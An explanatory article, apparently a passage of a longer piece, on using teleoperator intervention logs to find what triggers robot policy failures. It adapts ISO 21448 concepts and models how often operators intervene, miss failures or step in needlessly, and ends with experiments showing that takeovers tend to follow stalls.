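# Teleoperator interventions and human takeovers as evidence of what triggers robot failures

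## Triggering conditions and what an intervention log records

A robot's policy is the learned controller that turns sensor readings, and sometimes a written or spoken instruction, into actions. Policies often fail in circumstances that their training did not cover, so companies and laboratories have people correct the robots, answer their requests for help or steer them out of difficulty. An intervention is any human input that changes what the robot would otherwise have done. Most entries in an intervention log record a moment when a person judged that the policy was failing, or monitoring software flagged it as failing, and engineers can search the log for recurring circumstances.

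A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour. The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles (ISO, 2022).

### A stall over a bottle

In a hypothetical case, a robot arm moves drinks from a kitchen counter to a tray and handles cans and cartons well. Someone then puts a clear plastic bottle full of hot tea under a bright lamp. The arm reaches over the bottle, dips, rises and dips again. After about twenty seconds, the gripper closes too high, on the cap, and the bottle starts to tip. An operator watching by video takes the controls, steadies the bottle and finishes the job.

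The triggering condition is the clear bottle under that lamp. It exposes a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness the system already had. The depth camera gets poor readings from clear plastic, and the training data included few clear bottles. The hazardous behaviour is the badly placed grip that tips a full bottle. The harm would have been a scald, but the operator intervened before it happened.

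A log entry reading "failed at bottle" could describe several different failures. *VioLA* (2026) reports tests in which a real humanoid robot had to take a bottle from a person, walk to a table and stand the bottle upright. Four policies each failed all five trials, in different ways. One kept reaching for the bottle but rarely closed its hand. Another closed its hand before reaching the bottle. A third grasped the bottle but never set off for the table. VioLA's own policy reached the table but let go while the bottle was tilted.

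Not every failure is a hazard. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, scores success and safety separately. In its clutter tasks, when the testers changed the target, wording, location or surroundings, 107 runs failed and none of them were unsafe. In its stacking tasks, under the same kinds of change, 34 of the robot's 77 successes were unsafe. An operator who steps in only when the task is going badly would not intervene in any of these 34 runs. Each would be a missed failure, meaning a failure or hazardous act during which nobody intervened.

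### ISO 21448's definitions

ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a later system reaction. That reaction must contribute either to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control but does not cause it. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free system that needs constant watching. A robot operator who has turned to another screen would be a similar case.

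A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, and ISO 21448 recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as not stating that the arm must handle clear containers. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the camera's trouble with clear plastic. Neither is a hardware or software fault, which ISO 26262 covers. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a study of a learned car controller, argues that ISO 21448 suits such systems for this reason. When a policy fails on a surface it wasn't tuned for, nothing has malfunctioned, so neither a search for faults nor the training score detects the failure.

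A triggering condition is often a combination of circumstances. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the standard.) The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the lane on a curved road. If either the curve or the vehicle were absent, the radar's narrow view would not matter. When a perception system misses an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) likewise counts both the object and whatever else hid it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, as part of the condition. So "clear bottle" may be an incomplete entry for the kitchen arm. The lamp or the pale counter may also matter, and one takeover is not enough to tell which. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition"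 until someone has established the effect. The equivalent for logs is a candidate condition, which is a circumstance inferred from a log but not yet confirmed by a test.

Definitions differ on whether a triggering condition must be external to the machine. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a shorter definition that admits only external conditions. ISO's notion of a scene is wider and can include the vehicle's tyre pressure. The wider reading is more useful for robots, since whether a bottle slips can depend on the state of the gripper pads.

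ISO never defines hazardous behaviour, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out, and the terms that might define it (hazard, triggering condition, functional insufficiency) already refer back to it. Anyone cataloguing a robot's triggering conditions therefore has to define hazardous behaviour first. For manipulation, one starting point is the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), which counts failures that can lead to physical harm, damage to objects, violation of a specified constraint or a state from which the task cannot recover. The tipping bottle meets that test, but twenty seconds of hovering probably does not.

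### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*), since one common scenario can contribute more risk than a thousand rare ones.

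Intervention logs are mainly useful for area 3. Nobody knew about the clear bottle before the first stall. If someone then reads the log entry and tests the suspicion, the scenario moves to area 2 and engineers can work on it. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use simulation to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. Their robot uses a learned policy and a seven-beam laser sensor to visit numbered tiles in a round arena full of obstacles. Language models write the obstacle layouts, and whenever a layout causes more than 24 crashes, or the robot reaches fewer than three quarters of its tiles on average, the software produces more like it. This method searches for difficult conditions, whereas a log records only those the robot happened to meet. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting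 Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, observe that the standard provides no concrete method for identifying new triggering conditions.

Clause 13 of the ISO standard, new in the 2022 edition, requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process before release and to run it while customers use the vehicle. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the manufacturer may need to reopen the risk evaluation if unknown hazards, insufficiencies or triggering conditions turn up, or if assumptions about traffic rules or the environment change. An onboard recorder can capture scenes in which the driver unexpectedly took over, though ISO gives this as an example and does not require it for every vehicle.

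The monitoring also serves to check whether the manufacturer's estimate of the remaining risk at release was accurate, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) mention in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. For this, the manufacturer needs not only takeover records but also the exposure, meaning how often vehicles met the condition whether or not anyone intervened.

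### Borrowing a road standard for robots

ISO wrote all of this for road vehicles, so applying it to robots is an adaptation. According to its catalogue entry, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers only series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, and is due for revision. It includes remote operation or assistance of a vehicle when this can lead to safety hazards. The standard therefore covers a robotaxi company's remote staff but not the person steering the kitchen arm.

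*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ANSI/RIA R15.08 for industrial mobile robots, which set requirements such as protective measures and integration into a workplace. For robots that run on AI, AISI Japan's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* (2026) calls for additional design guidelines to address risks that mechanical and functional safety cannot handle. In one of its planned trials, people will remotely operate ten mobile robots with AI support, and the evaluation methods include log analysis.

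Most of the vocabulary carries over easily from cars to robots. "Vehicle level" becomes the level of the whole robot, and the operational design domain, the conditions the designers specified the system for, becomes a list of rooms, objects, lighting and tasks. The fallback is harder to translate. A car that cannot finish its trip can often reduce the risk by stopping somewhere safe, but freezing does little to reduce the risk when a robot arm is holding a pan of boiling water, and letting go does even less.

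### Who decides, and who moves the machine

Intervention logs group several kinds of event under one heading. Readers can distinguish them by asking who decided that the event should happen and who controlled the motion afterwards.

| Event | Who decides | Who then controls the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A watching person, or software that hands over | The person |
| Remote assistance | Either side can start it | The machine, with a person's advice or approval |
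| Robot-gated request | The robot's software or a separate monitor | The person or the machine, depending on the reply |
| Emergency stop | A person at the button, or a safety device | Nobody: the machine halts |
| Disengagement | The automated system or the safety driver of a test vehicle | The safety driver |

The rows overlap because "robot-gated request" refers to how an event began and "takeover" refers to what followed. In a human-gated arrangement, a person watches and decides when to step in. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the operator does this by pushing a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for motion in three dimensions, whose velocity command overrides the policy. *Recova* (2026) is closer to the robot-gated kind. Its software compares recent camera frames with the opening scene. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, the operator demonstrates the task. If the scene is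 in disarray, the software tries a learned recovery skill and calls the operator only when no skill applies or the attempt fails.

*Recova* also has a rule that after two interventions in a row on a task, the next attempt is a full human demonstration. The policy does not run during that attempt, so logging it as a policy failure would inflate the failure count for the object involved.

Some corrections fall between advice and full control. The supervisor in *Reasoning on Call* (2026) is an AI agent, but its range of responses would also suit a human operator. It can cut short the queued actions so that the robot looks again sooner, adjust a gripper pose, or take over a whole subtask, during which policy commands stop. The system also routinely calls the agent before every grasp and release, and the agent may simply approve, so these calls provide little evidence about failure.

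An emergency stop is also not always evidence of a robot failure. A person may press the button because the policy is misbehaving or because a child has walked in. The word "disengagement" is a term used in road testing of autonomous vehicles, and California defines it in law.

### What a useful row holds

For the kitchen arm, a row that could support a search for triggering conditions might look like this.

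| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hovering from 14:02:10, takeover at 14:02:31, control returned at 14:02:50 | Separates the robot's trouble from the operator's reaction |
| Policy version | Build number and settings | A retrained policy may not share the weakness |
| Sensor history | Images, joint positions and gripper force from the preceding minute | Shows the scene and how the trouble developed |
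| Task | Move nine drinks to the tray; seventh item | Allows comparison with other attempts |
| Who started it | The operator, without an alert | Shows whether the monitor missed the problem |
| Input given | 19 seconds of manual steering | Distinguishes a takeover from advice |
| Outcome | Bottle upright, nothing spilled, task finished | Shows whether the intervention helped |
| Stated reason | "It couldn't see the bottle and was about to knock it over" | Supplies what the sensors may have missed |

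The sensor history has to reach back past the onset, the moment the robot's behaviour began to go wrong, which can be much earlier in long tasks. Kim and colleagues describe planning errors that lie dormant until the robot touches some later object. A ten-second recording would include the contact but miss the error. Longer recordings use more storage and bandwidth, and they capture more of people's private lives.

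Sensor data also omit whatever the robot's sensors missed. ISO notes that the scene a vehicle perceives is an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of the real one. If a depth camera does not register a clear plastic bottle, its recording will show the arm hesitating over an empty counter. A second viewpoint helps, and so does the operator's stated reason, although the operator made that judgement quickly while saving the bottle.

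The outcome field also matters because an engineer who lacks either the outcomes or the policy's record when left alone could blame the policy for failures that the interventions may have contributed to. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI supervisor over a robot policy and found 11 tasks that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision, all with interventions. In three of them, the supervisor's corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then held the gripper shut, which prevented a second try. The same study describes a possibly unneeded intervention in which the supervisor, after an apparent false alarm, told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

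### Three measures

People who compare robots by their interventions use at least three figures, and often speak of each as "the intervention rate".

- The share of time under human control is the time during which a person controls the motion, divided by total operating time. For vehicles, distance can replace time.
- Interventions per task is the number of interventions divided by the number of tasks attempted. For vehicles the usual divisor is kilometres or miles.
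- The share of tasks touched is the number of tasks with at least one intervention, divided by the number attempted.

Suppose robots A and B each attempt 100 tasks in ten hours. Robot A needs 40 takeovers of 15 seconds, all within 10 difficult tasks. Robot B needs 20 takeovers of 90 seconds, each in a different task.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under human control | 1.7% | 5.0% | A |
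| Interventions per task | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| Share of tasks touched | 10% | 20% | A |

B's maker can truthfully advertise half as many interventions, and A's maker can truthfully advertise that nine tasks in ten need no human. With a quicker operator, who needs 15 seconds instead of 90, robot B's share of time under human control falls to 0.8%, below A's, though the robot has not changed. Equipment can also affect the intervention rate, so *UniIntervene* used the same robot platform, cameras and control device for every method it compared.

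Robot A's 40 takeovers may provide less evidence about triggering conditions than they appear to. If each of the 10 difficult tasks includes one transparent bottle and the arm fumbles it four times, the log has 40 rows but only 10 separate encounters. With remote assistance, the figures instead understate human involvement. A robot whose operators only approve its plans, and never steer it, spends no time under human control, even if someone has to approve a plan in every task.

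## What an intervention can and cannot prove

How often a log records an intervention depends on both the robot and the person watching it. A small probability model separates their effects. Its unit is one exposure to a condition *c*, such as one attempt to pick up a clear bottle, with at most one intervention counted per exposure. Three quantities then determine how often the log gains an entry.

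- *p* is the chance that the robot would fail if nobody intervened.
- *s* is the chance of an intervention when the robot would fail, which makes it a needed one.
- *f* is the chance of an intervention when the robot would have coped alone, which makes it an unneeded one.

An entry can come about in either way, so the model adds the two together:

P(intervention | c) = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The left side is the probability of an intervention given condition *c*. The three quantities on the right are specific to one policy version, one group of operators and one definition of failure, and changing any of these can change their values. The equation also holds for robot-gated arrangements, where *s* and *f* mostly describe the monitoring software. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, use a similar equation, with one intervention probability for when the robot's progress has stalled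 and another for the rest of the time.

### One equation, three unknowns

Engineers who know the exposure can calculate the left side, *r*, by dividing interventions by exposures. This is the only number they can get from the log, but the right side has three unknowns.

Suppose operators intervened in 122 of 400 attempts on clear bottles, so *r* is 0.305. The robot might have gone on to fail in exactly those 122 attempts, or it might never have failed and every takeover was a false alarm. If operators were equally likely to intervene whether or not the robot was going to fail, so that *s* and *f* are both 0.305, then *p* could be anything from 0 to 1 and the log would look the same.

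Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, where *p* is the true share of people with a disease, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, note that the simplest model has three parameters and only one piece of information from the data. If someone can supply *s* and *f* from elsewhere, rearranging the equation gives the answer:

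p = (r − f) / (s − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes when this formula fails. When *s* equals *f*, the denominator is zero. The test then comes out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy, so it carries no information about who is sick. The formula can also give an answer below 0 or above 1, which means that the assumed *s* and *f* could not have produced the observed rate *r*, because *r* is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. The bottle log therefore rules out *s* and *f* both being below 0.305.

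Even decent estimates of *s* and *f* can leave *p* very uncertain. In Edwards and colleagues' worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

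A log that doesn't record exposures is worse, because it gives only a count of interventions. That count is the number of exposures multiplied by *r*, which brings the number of unknowns to four. An engineer can use the counts to work out what share of interventions involved clear bottles, but would also need to know how many clear bottles the robot encountered to work out how often they led to an intervention.

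### Three conditions with 400 exposures each

In this invented example, a robot encounters each of three conditions 400 times. The first is the clear bottle. In the second, an object slips in the gripper where the operator's camera cannot see it. In the third, the arm moves fast near a person, and the operators are quick to take over.

| Condition | p | s | f | Would fail | Needed interventions | Unneeded interventions | All interventions |
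|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bottle | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 120 | 108 | 14 | 122 |
| Slip hidden from the camera | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 120 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Fast motion near a person | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 8 | 8 | 118 | 126 |

Fast motion near a person has by far the lowest failure rate, but an engineer who sees only the last column would put it at the top of the list. The robot fails equally often with clear bottles and hidden slips, but the same engineer would conclude that clear bottles are about 4.5 times as troublesome. That difference comes entirely from what the operators can see.

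A single intervention is also stronger evidence in some conditions than in others. Its strength depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*, which is how many times more likely an intervention is when the robot would fail than when it would cope. The ratio is 18 for the clear bottle and 20 for the hidden slip, but only about 3.3 for fast motion near a person. Operators rarely intervene over a hidden slip, but when they do, the robot was going to fail 90% of the time. For fast motion near a person, the figure is about 6%.

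Jumpy operators are only part of the reason for this. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Lewis and Torgerson describe a cattle farm where about 1% of the herd has bovine tuberculosis. A blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and wrongly flags only 3.5% of healthy ones, but an animal that tests positive still has only a 20% chance of being infected. The same arithmetic applies to a robot policy as it improves. If *f* stays constant while *p* falls, unneeded interventions make up a growing share of the log.

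The third condition also shows that a small error in *f* can greatly change the estimated failure rate. With *s* at 1.00 and *f* at 0.30, the formula correctly gives a failure rate of 2%. If the engineer instead believes that *f* is 0.25, the formula gives 8.5% from the same log, more than four times the true rate, and if the engineer believes it is 0.32, the estimate is negative.

### Why *s* and *f* vary

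Values of *s* and *f* measured in one setting may not hold in another. Lewis and Torgerson warn of this problem in medicine, where a test's accuracy depends on the population it is used on. An operator's accuracy similarly depends on the type of failure. Someone who catches 90% of fumbled bottles may catch 20% of hidden slips in the same shift.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a formal account of when people intervene. They ask the reader to imagine a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, and then towards a plastic one. People are likelier to intervene for the glass jar because the outcome would be worse. In their model, a person compares the value of the action they would take with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and then subtracts the effort of intervening:

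P(intervention) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the gap in value is 3 for the glass jar and 0.5 for the plastic one, and the effort is 1. The chance of an intervention is then about 98% for the glass jar and 31% for the plastic one, even if the robot is equally likely to hit either. If a clumsier control device raises the effort to 2, the chances fall to about 84% and 7%.

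The comparison depends on what the operator expects the robot to do, because they have to decide before seeing its next action. An operator who has watched a policy fumble bottles all week will take over sooner than one who has just arrived. Reaction time also matters, and experimenters have measured it directly.

When Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to train robots, they treat the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough, since the person chose not to step in. This is often reasonable. In the example, the robot would have failed in only about 4% of the clear-bottle attempts in which nobody intervened. For the hidden slip, however, the figure is about 26%, barely below the 30% expected before checking the log, because the operators couldn't see those grasps and so hadn't judged them good enough.

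### Frequency is not risk

Correcting the counts for *s* and *f* would give failure rates, but an engineer would also need to know how bad each failure is to rank the conditions by danger. Rankings by frequency and by danger can differ widely, as in the US crash statistics that *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) compares with Waymo's own record. Rear-end collisions make up 34% of all collisions but 5% of fatal ones, while collisions in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist make up 2% of all collisions and 33% of fatal ones.

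Suppose a hidden slip causes 1 unit of harm (a broken cup), a tipped bottle of hot tea causes 5, and a blow to a person causes 500. If nobody is watching the robot, the expected harm per exposure from each type of failure is its harm multiplied by its failure rate. If operators are watching and each intervention prevents the harm completely, only the failures they miss add to the expected harm.

| Condition | Harm per failure | Expected harm without an operator | Expected harm with an operator |
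|---|---|---|---|
| Slip hidden from the camera | 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Clear bottle | 5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Fast motion near a person | 500 | 10 | 0 |

Removing the operators reverses the order. Fast motion near a person does no damage while operators are present, when the hidden slip does the most, but it is by far the worst of the three conditions without them. A company that plans to remove its operators should therefore examine fast motion near a person closely, even though it has never hurt anyone, and should not dismiss it because 118 of the takeovers there were unneeded.

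The zero in the last column is also correct only if every takeover works, because *s* describes only whether an intervention happens. If one takeover in ten came too late to prevent the blow, the expected harm with an operator would be 1.0 per exposure and the condition would again rank first. Rescues do fail. With the AI supervisor in *Body and Soul*, the policy completed 11 of the 29 scenes it had failed alone through poor decisions and 24 of the 50 it had failed through poor execution. These figures reflect both how often the supervisor stepped in and how often stepping in helped.

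### Missed failures and unneeded interventions

In the model, a share *p*(1 − *s*) of all exposures end in a missed failure. Missed failures leave no entry, so the log undercounts failures most in the conditions where operators notice them least. In the example, operators missed 96 of the 120 hidden slips and 12 of the 120 bottle failures.

In safety argument templates written for the UK's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) argue that disengagement data from road tests probably understate the failures of individual sensors. They reason that a failure may go unreported if another part of the vehicle made up for it, or if it went undetected and did not end in a crash.

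Operators can also become more likely to miss a failure as the robot improves. An operator who sees a fumble every few days may be less alert than one who sees a fumble every few minutes. Suppose that a new policy version cuts the failure rate on clear bottles from 0.30 to 0.10, but the operators' *s* falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Interventions per 400 attempts fall from 122 to 38, but missed failures rise from 12 to 20. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that a safety case for road tests has to account for both the failures that testers expect and how effectively human supervisors handle those failures in practice.

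A monitor trained on interventions can learn to miss the same failures that operators miss. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) built a failure detector for a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches, and trained it partly on periods when an operator had taken control. Adding those periods raised its average precision, a score that reaches 1 for a perfect detector, from 0.38 to 0.82. But the test labels also came from takeovers, so, as Sa and colleagues say, the score measures agreement with where the operator intervened, not with an independent notion of failure. A detector's score would not drop if it missed every slip the operator couldn't see. *Body and Soul* similarly notes that estimating the share of real stalls its alerts catch requires independent labels for all of them.

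Unneeded interventions, a share (1 − *p*)*f* of all exposures, distort the log in the opposite direction by adding entries for conditions that make people nervous. How common these interventions are depends heavily on what the log counts. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not disengaged, and found no contact in more than 99.9% of cases. Bloomfield and colleagues cite other Waymo simulations suggesting that about one in five *reported* manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. The two figures have different denominators. Schwall and colleagues counted every time automated driving ended, for any reason, whereas California's rules at the time required reports only of certain safety-relevant disengagements.

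Some manufacturers have left manual disengagements that they considered unnecessary out of their reports, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. This helps only if whoever deletes the entries can tell which interventions were unneeded. If they guess wrong, they remove real failures, and the log then reflects their judgement as well as the operator's.

### Unequal exposure

The example gave every condition 400 exposures, but in a real workplace some conditions occur more often than others. This bias, unequal exposure, can make common conditions look more dangerous than rare ones even when they aren't. If the robot had met 2,000 hidden slips, with *p*, *s* and *f* unchanged, the log would contain about 134 interventions for them, more than for either of the other conditions. An easy object can also top the list. If cardboard cups lead to an intervention only 4% of the time but the robot handles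 4,000 of them, they will produce 160 entries, against 122 for the clear bottles.

Official records can have the same gap. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports on automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but companies do not have to tell it how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so it warns that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure. It adds that a manufacturer whose vehicles transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, which is a difference in *s* in the model.

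Drug regulators have faced this problem for longer, because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily and nobody knows how many don't report them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using the rate of such reports to classify a side effect's frequency.

Even when we know how often a robot faced a condition, the cases within that condition may differ. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that California's data give the miles driven but not the type of road, and that vehicles tested mainly on motorways will probably have fewer disengagements than those tested on crowded city streets. Similarly, a "clear bottle" category could include both empty bottles in daylight and full ones under a lamp.

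### Outcomes that a takeover cuts off

When an operator takes the controls, we can't observe what the robot would have done next, and the quantity *p* concerns those unobserved outcomes. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that in their own tests, the outcome of an event with an operator on board may not reflect what the same vehicle would have experienced without one.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the usual example, bail. Courts want to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but if a judge keeps someone in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up. The outcome is missing most often for the defendants the judge was most worried about.

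An engineer who studies only uninterrupted runs will greatly underestimate failure rates. In the example, 278 clear-bottle attempts ran without an intervention and 12 of them failed, a rate of about 4%, while the true rate is 30%. For fast motion near a person, none of the 274 uninterrupted runs failed, because the operators had intervened in all eight runs that would have failed.

A standard correction gives extra weight to the kinds of case that analysts rarely see completed. If operators let the arm finish only one in ten of its lunges at a shelf, each completed lunge counts ten times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that this often fails because every kind of case must have some chance of running to its end. If operators always take over when the arm heads for someone's face, analysts have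 no completed cases to weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose accepting experts' judgment when they are nearly unanimous. For robots, that would mean recording a failure whenever almost every operator would have taken over. This seems reasonable for an arm driving into a wall, but less so near people. The proposal assumes that experts act on the outcome they predict, and an operator may take over when they see only a 2% chance of a blow to the head.

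The operator may also notice things that the log does not record, such as a grinding noise from the wrist joint. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation for decision makers such as judges. For certain measures of error, it obtains only a range of possible answers, which is called partial identification.

A simple range for the failure rate without intervention can be calculated for robots too, provided that somebody checks how every uninterrupted run ended. The low end assumes that every intervention was unneeded, so the only failures were the missed ones. The high end assumes that every intervention prevented a failure. For the clear bottle, the failure rate therefore lies between 3% and 33.5% (12 to 134 failures in 400 attempts). For fast motion near a person, it lies between 0 and 31.5%. For the hidden slip, the range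 is only 24% to about 31%, because the operators intervened less often. Frequent intervention widens the range, leaving more uncertainty about how often the robot would fail alone.

There is some evidence that a robot in trouble can recover without help. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put simulated robots into states where a task had already gone wrong, such as a lost grip or a displaced object, and let policies continue. On one of their two platforms, the best policy completed the task in 64.4% of attempts. An operator who takes over at the first sign of trouble could easily be preventing a recovery.

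Li and colleagues kept only the situations that a set of reference policies escaped between 10% and 90% of the time, which removed the trivial and the hopeless ones, so the figure does not estimate how many takeovers are unneeded. Recovery also depends on which policy is running. On the other platform, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations drawn from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Part of that gap is expected, because each situation came from a run that the original policy had failed. Still, an engineer who wants to know what a takeover prevented should replay the situation with the policy that was running at the time.

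### Operating limits

Some conditions never appear in the log because operators keep the robot away from them. Waymo's driverless cars in the study by Schwall and colleagues drove in part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and stayed off the road in heavy rain and dust storms. Their driverless record therefore contains no evidence about heavy rain, and without any exposure to it, an intervention rate can't be calculated.

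Limits of this kind are easy to account for when someone has written them down, but harder when they are informal. Kitchen staff who have seen the arm tip one bottle of tea may start moving clear bottles out of its reach before they switch it on. The log then shows fewer interventions over clear bottles, just as it would if engineers had fixed the problem. A record of exposure would distinguish the two cases, because it would show whether the number of clear bottles within reach had also fallen.

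### What silence proves

If the robot meets a new condition 400 times and nobody intervenes, we can say with 95% confidence that the intervention rate is at most about 0.75%. For a true intervention rate of *r* and independent exposures, the chance of seeing no interventions is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.0075.

Medical researchers simplify this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* if an event does not occur in *n* cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends the rule but tells reviewers to ask first how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

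That question is about *s*. The bound applies to interventions, and getting from there to failures takes another step. Since unneeded interventions can only add to the total, *p*·*s* cannot be larger than the intervention rate, which gives

p ≤ 3 / (n·s)

If the operators catch every failure, the failure rate is at most 0.75%. If they catch one in five, as with the hidden slip, it could be as high as 3.75%, or 15 failures in 400 exposures with none of them logged. Lowering the limit to 0.75% would then take 2,000 exposures with no log entry. If the operators cannot detect the failure at all, *s* is zero and an empty log gives no information about *p*, however many exposures it covers.

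| Chance of catching a failure (s) | Highest failure rate compatible with silence in 400 exposures |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75% |
| 0.50 | 1.5% |
| 0.20 | 3.75% |
| 0.05 | 15% |
| 0 | 100% |

An absence of interventions is still evidence against a high failure rate when *s* is low but known. In the earlier example, it would rule out the hidden slip's 30% failure rate, because even inattentive operators would have intervened about 27 times.

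The calculation also assumes that the exposures are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that developers typically update the vehicles during road testing, so the failure rate may not stay constant. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same software version. Independence is a particular problem for robots because they repeat themselves. If the 400 exposures consist of ten attempts at each of 40 bottles, and the arm does the same thing with a given bottle every time, there are only 40 independent observations. The limit on the intervention rate then rises from 0.75% to about 7%.

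A log with no interventions can even be suspicious. If operators take over unnecessarily in 5% of clear-bottle attempts, 400 attempts should produce about 20 interventions even with a flawless robot. If the log shows none, the more likely explanations are that the operators have changed their habits, that nobody was watching or that the recorder was broken.

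## Experiments on when people decide to take over

The chances *s* and *f* describe whether an operator intervenes, but an engineer looking for a cause also needs to know how long the operator waited, because whatever triggered the failure may be out of view by the time the operator takes over. Recent experiments suggest that operators often react when a robot has stopped making progress, and that how long they wait depends on who they are and what they expect of the robot.

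### Takeovers follow stalls

The most detailed evidence comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues, who had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. Each person supervised one training run per task, for a total of 24 runs with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded time steps. Participants watched two camera views, one of the workspace and one close to the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse.

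To judge the robot's situation at each takeover, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions. V\*(s) estimates how good it is to be in situation *s*, and Q\*(s, a) estimates how good it is to take action *a* there. The only reward was for finishing the task, and it shrank with every step, so both functions in effect measure how many steps remain. If each step multiplies the value by 0.99, the value is about 0.45 when the robot is 80 steps from finishing and about 0.55 when it is 60 steps away.

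People seemed to take over in response to a recent lack of progress rather than a single bad action. Before takeovers, V\* had typically levelled off or fallen, and progress was lower than elsewhere for every participant and every task. The ratio between the value of the robot's action and that of the best available action, however, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. With the kitchen arm, too, each dip towards the bottle is sensible, and the trouble shows only after several dips have brought the bottle no closer to the tray.

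Part of this contrast comes from the measure used. With a discount of 0.99, an action that wastes two steps lowers the ratio only to 0.98, so the comparison could easily miss any mistake less serious than dropping the object. The evidence that stalls precede takeovers is therefore stronger than the evidence that single bad actions don't matter.

The researchers turned the finding into a formula for the chance of a takeover at time *t*:

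P(takeover) = α if V\*(s at time t) − V\*(s at time t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

*k* is how many steps the person looks back, and δ is the smallest gain that counts as progress. The chance of a takeover is α when the robot has stalled and β when it hasn't. Suppose *k* is 20 and δ is 0.05. If the arm has gone from 80 steps away to 60, it has gained 0.10 and β applies, but if it has hovered at 80, it has gained nothing and α applies. The researchers searched for the *k* (from 1 to 32 steps) and δ that best fitted the human data, and used one setting for all people and tasks.

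They then tested the formula on human data they had held back, and compared it with a rule based on the current action and with random guessing at the human intervention rate. Precision is the share of flagged moments at which a person intervened, and recall is the share of interventions that the method flagged.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Too little recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
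| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 8.4% |

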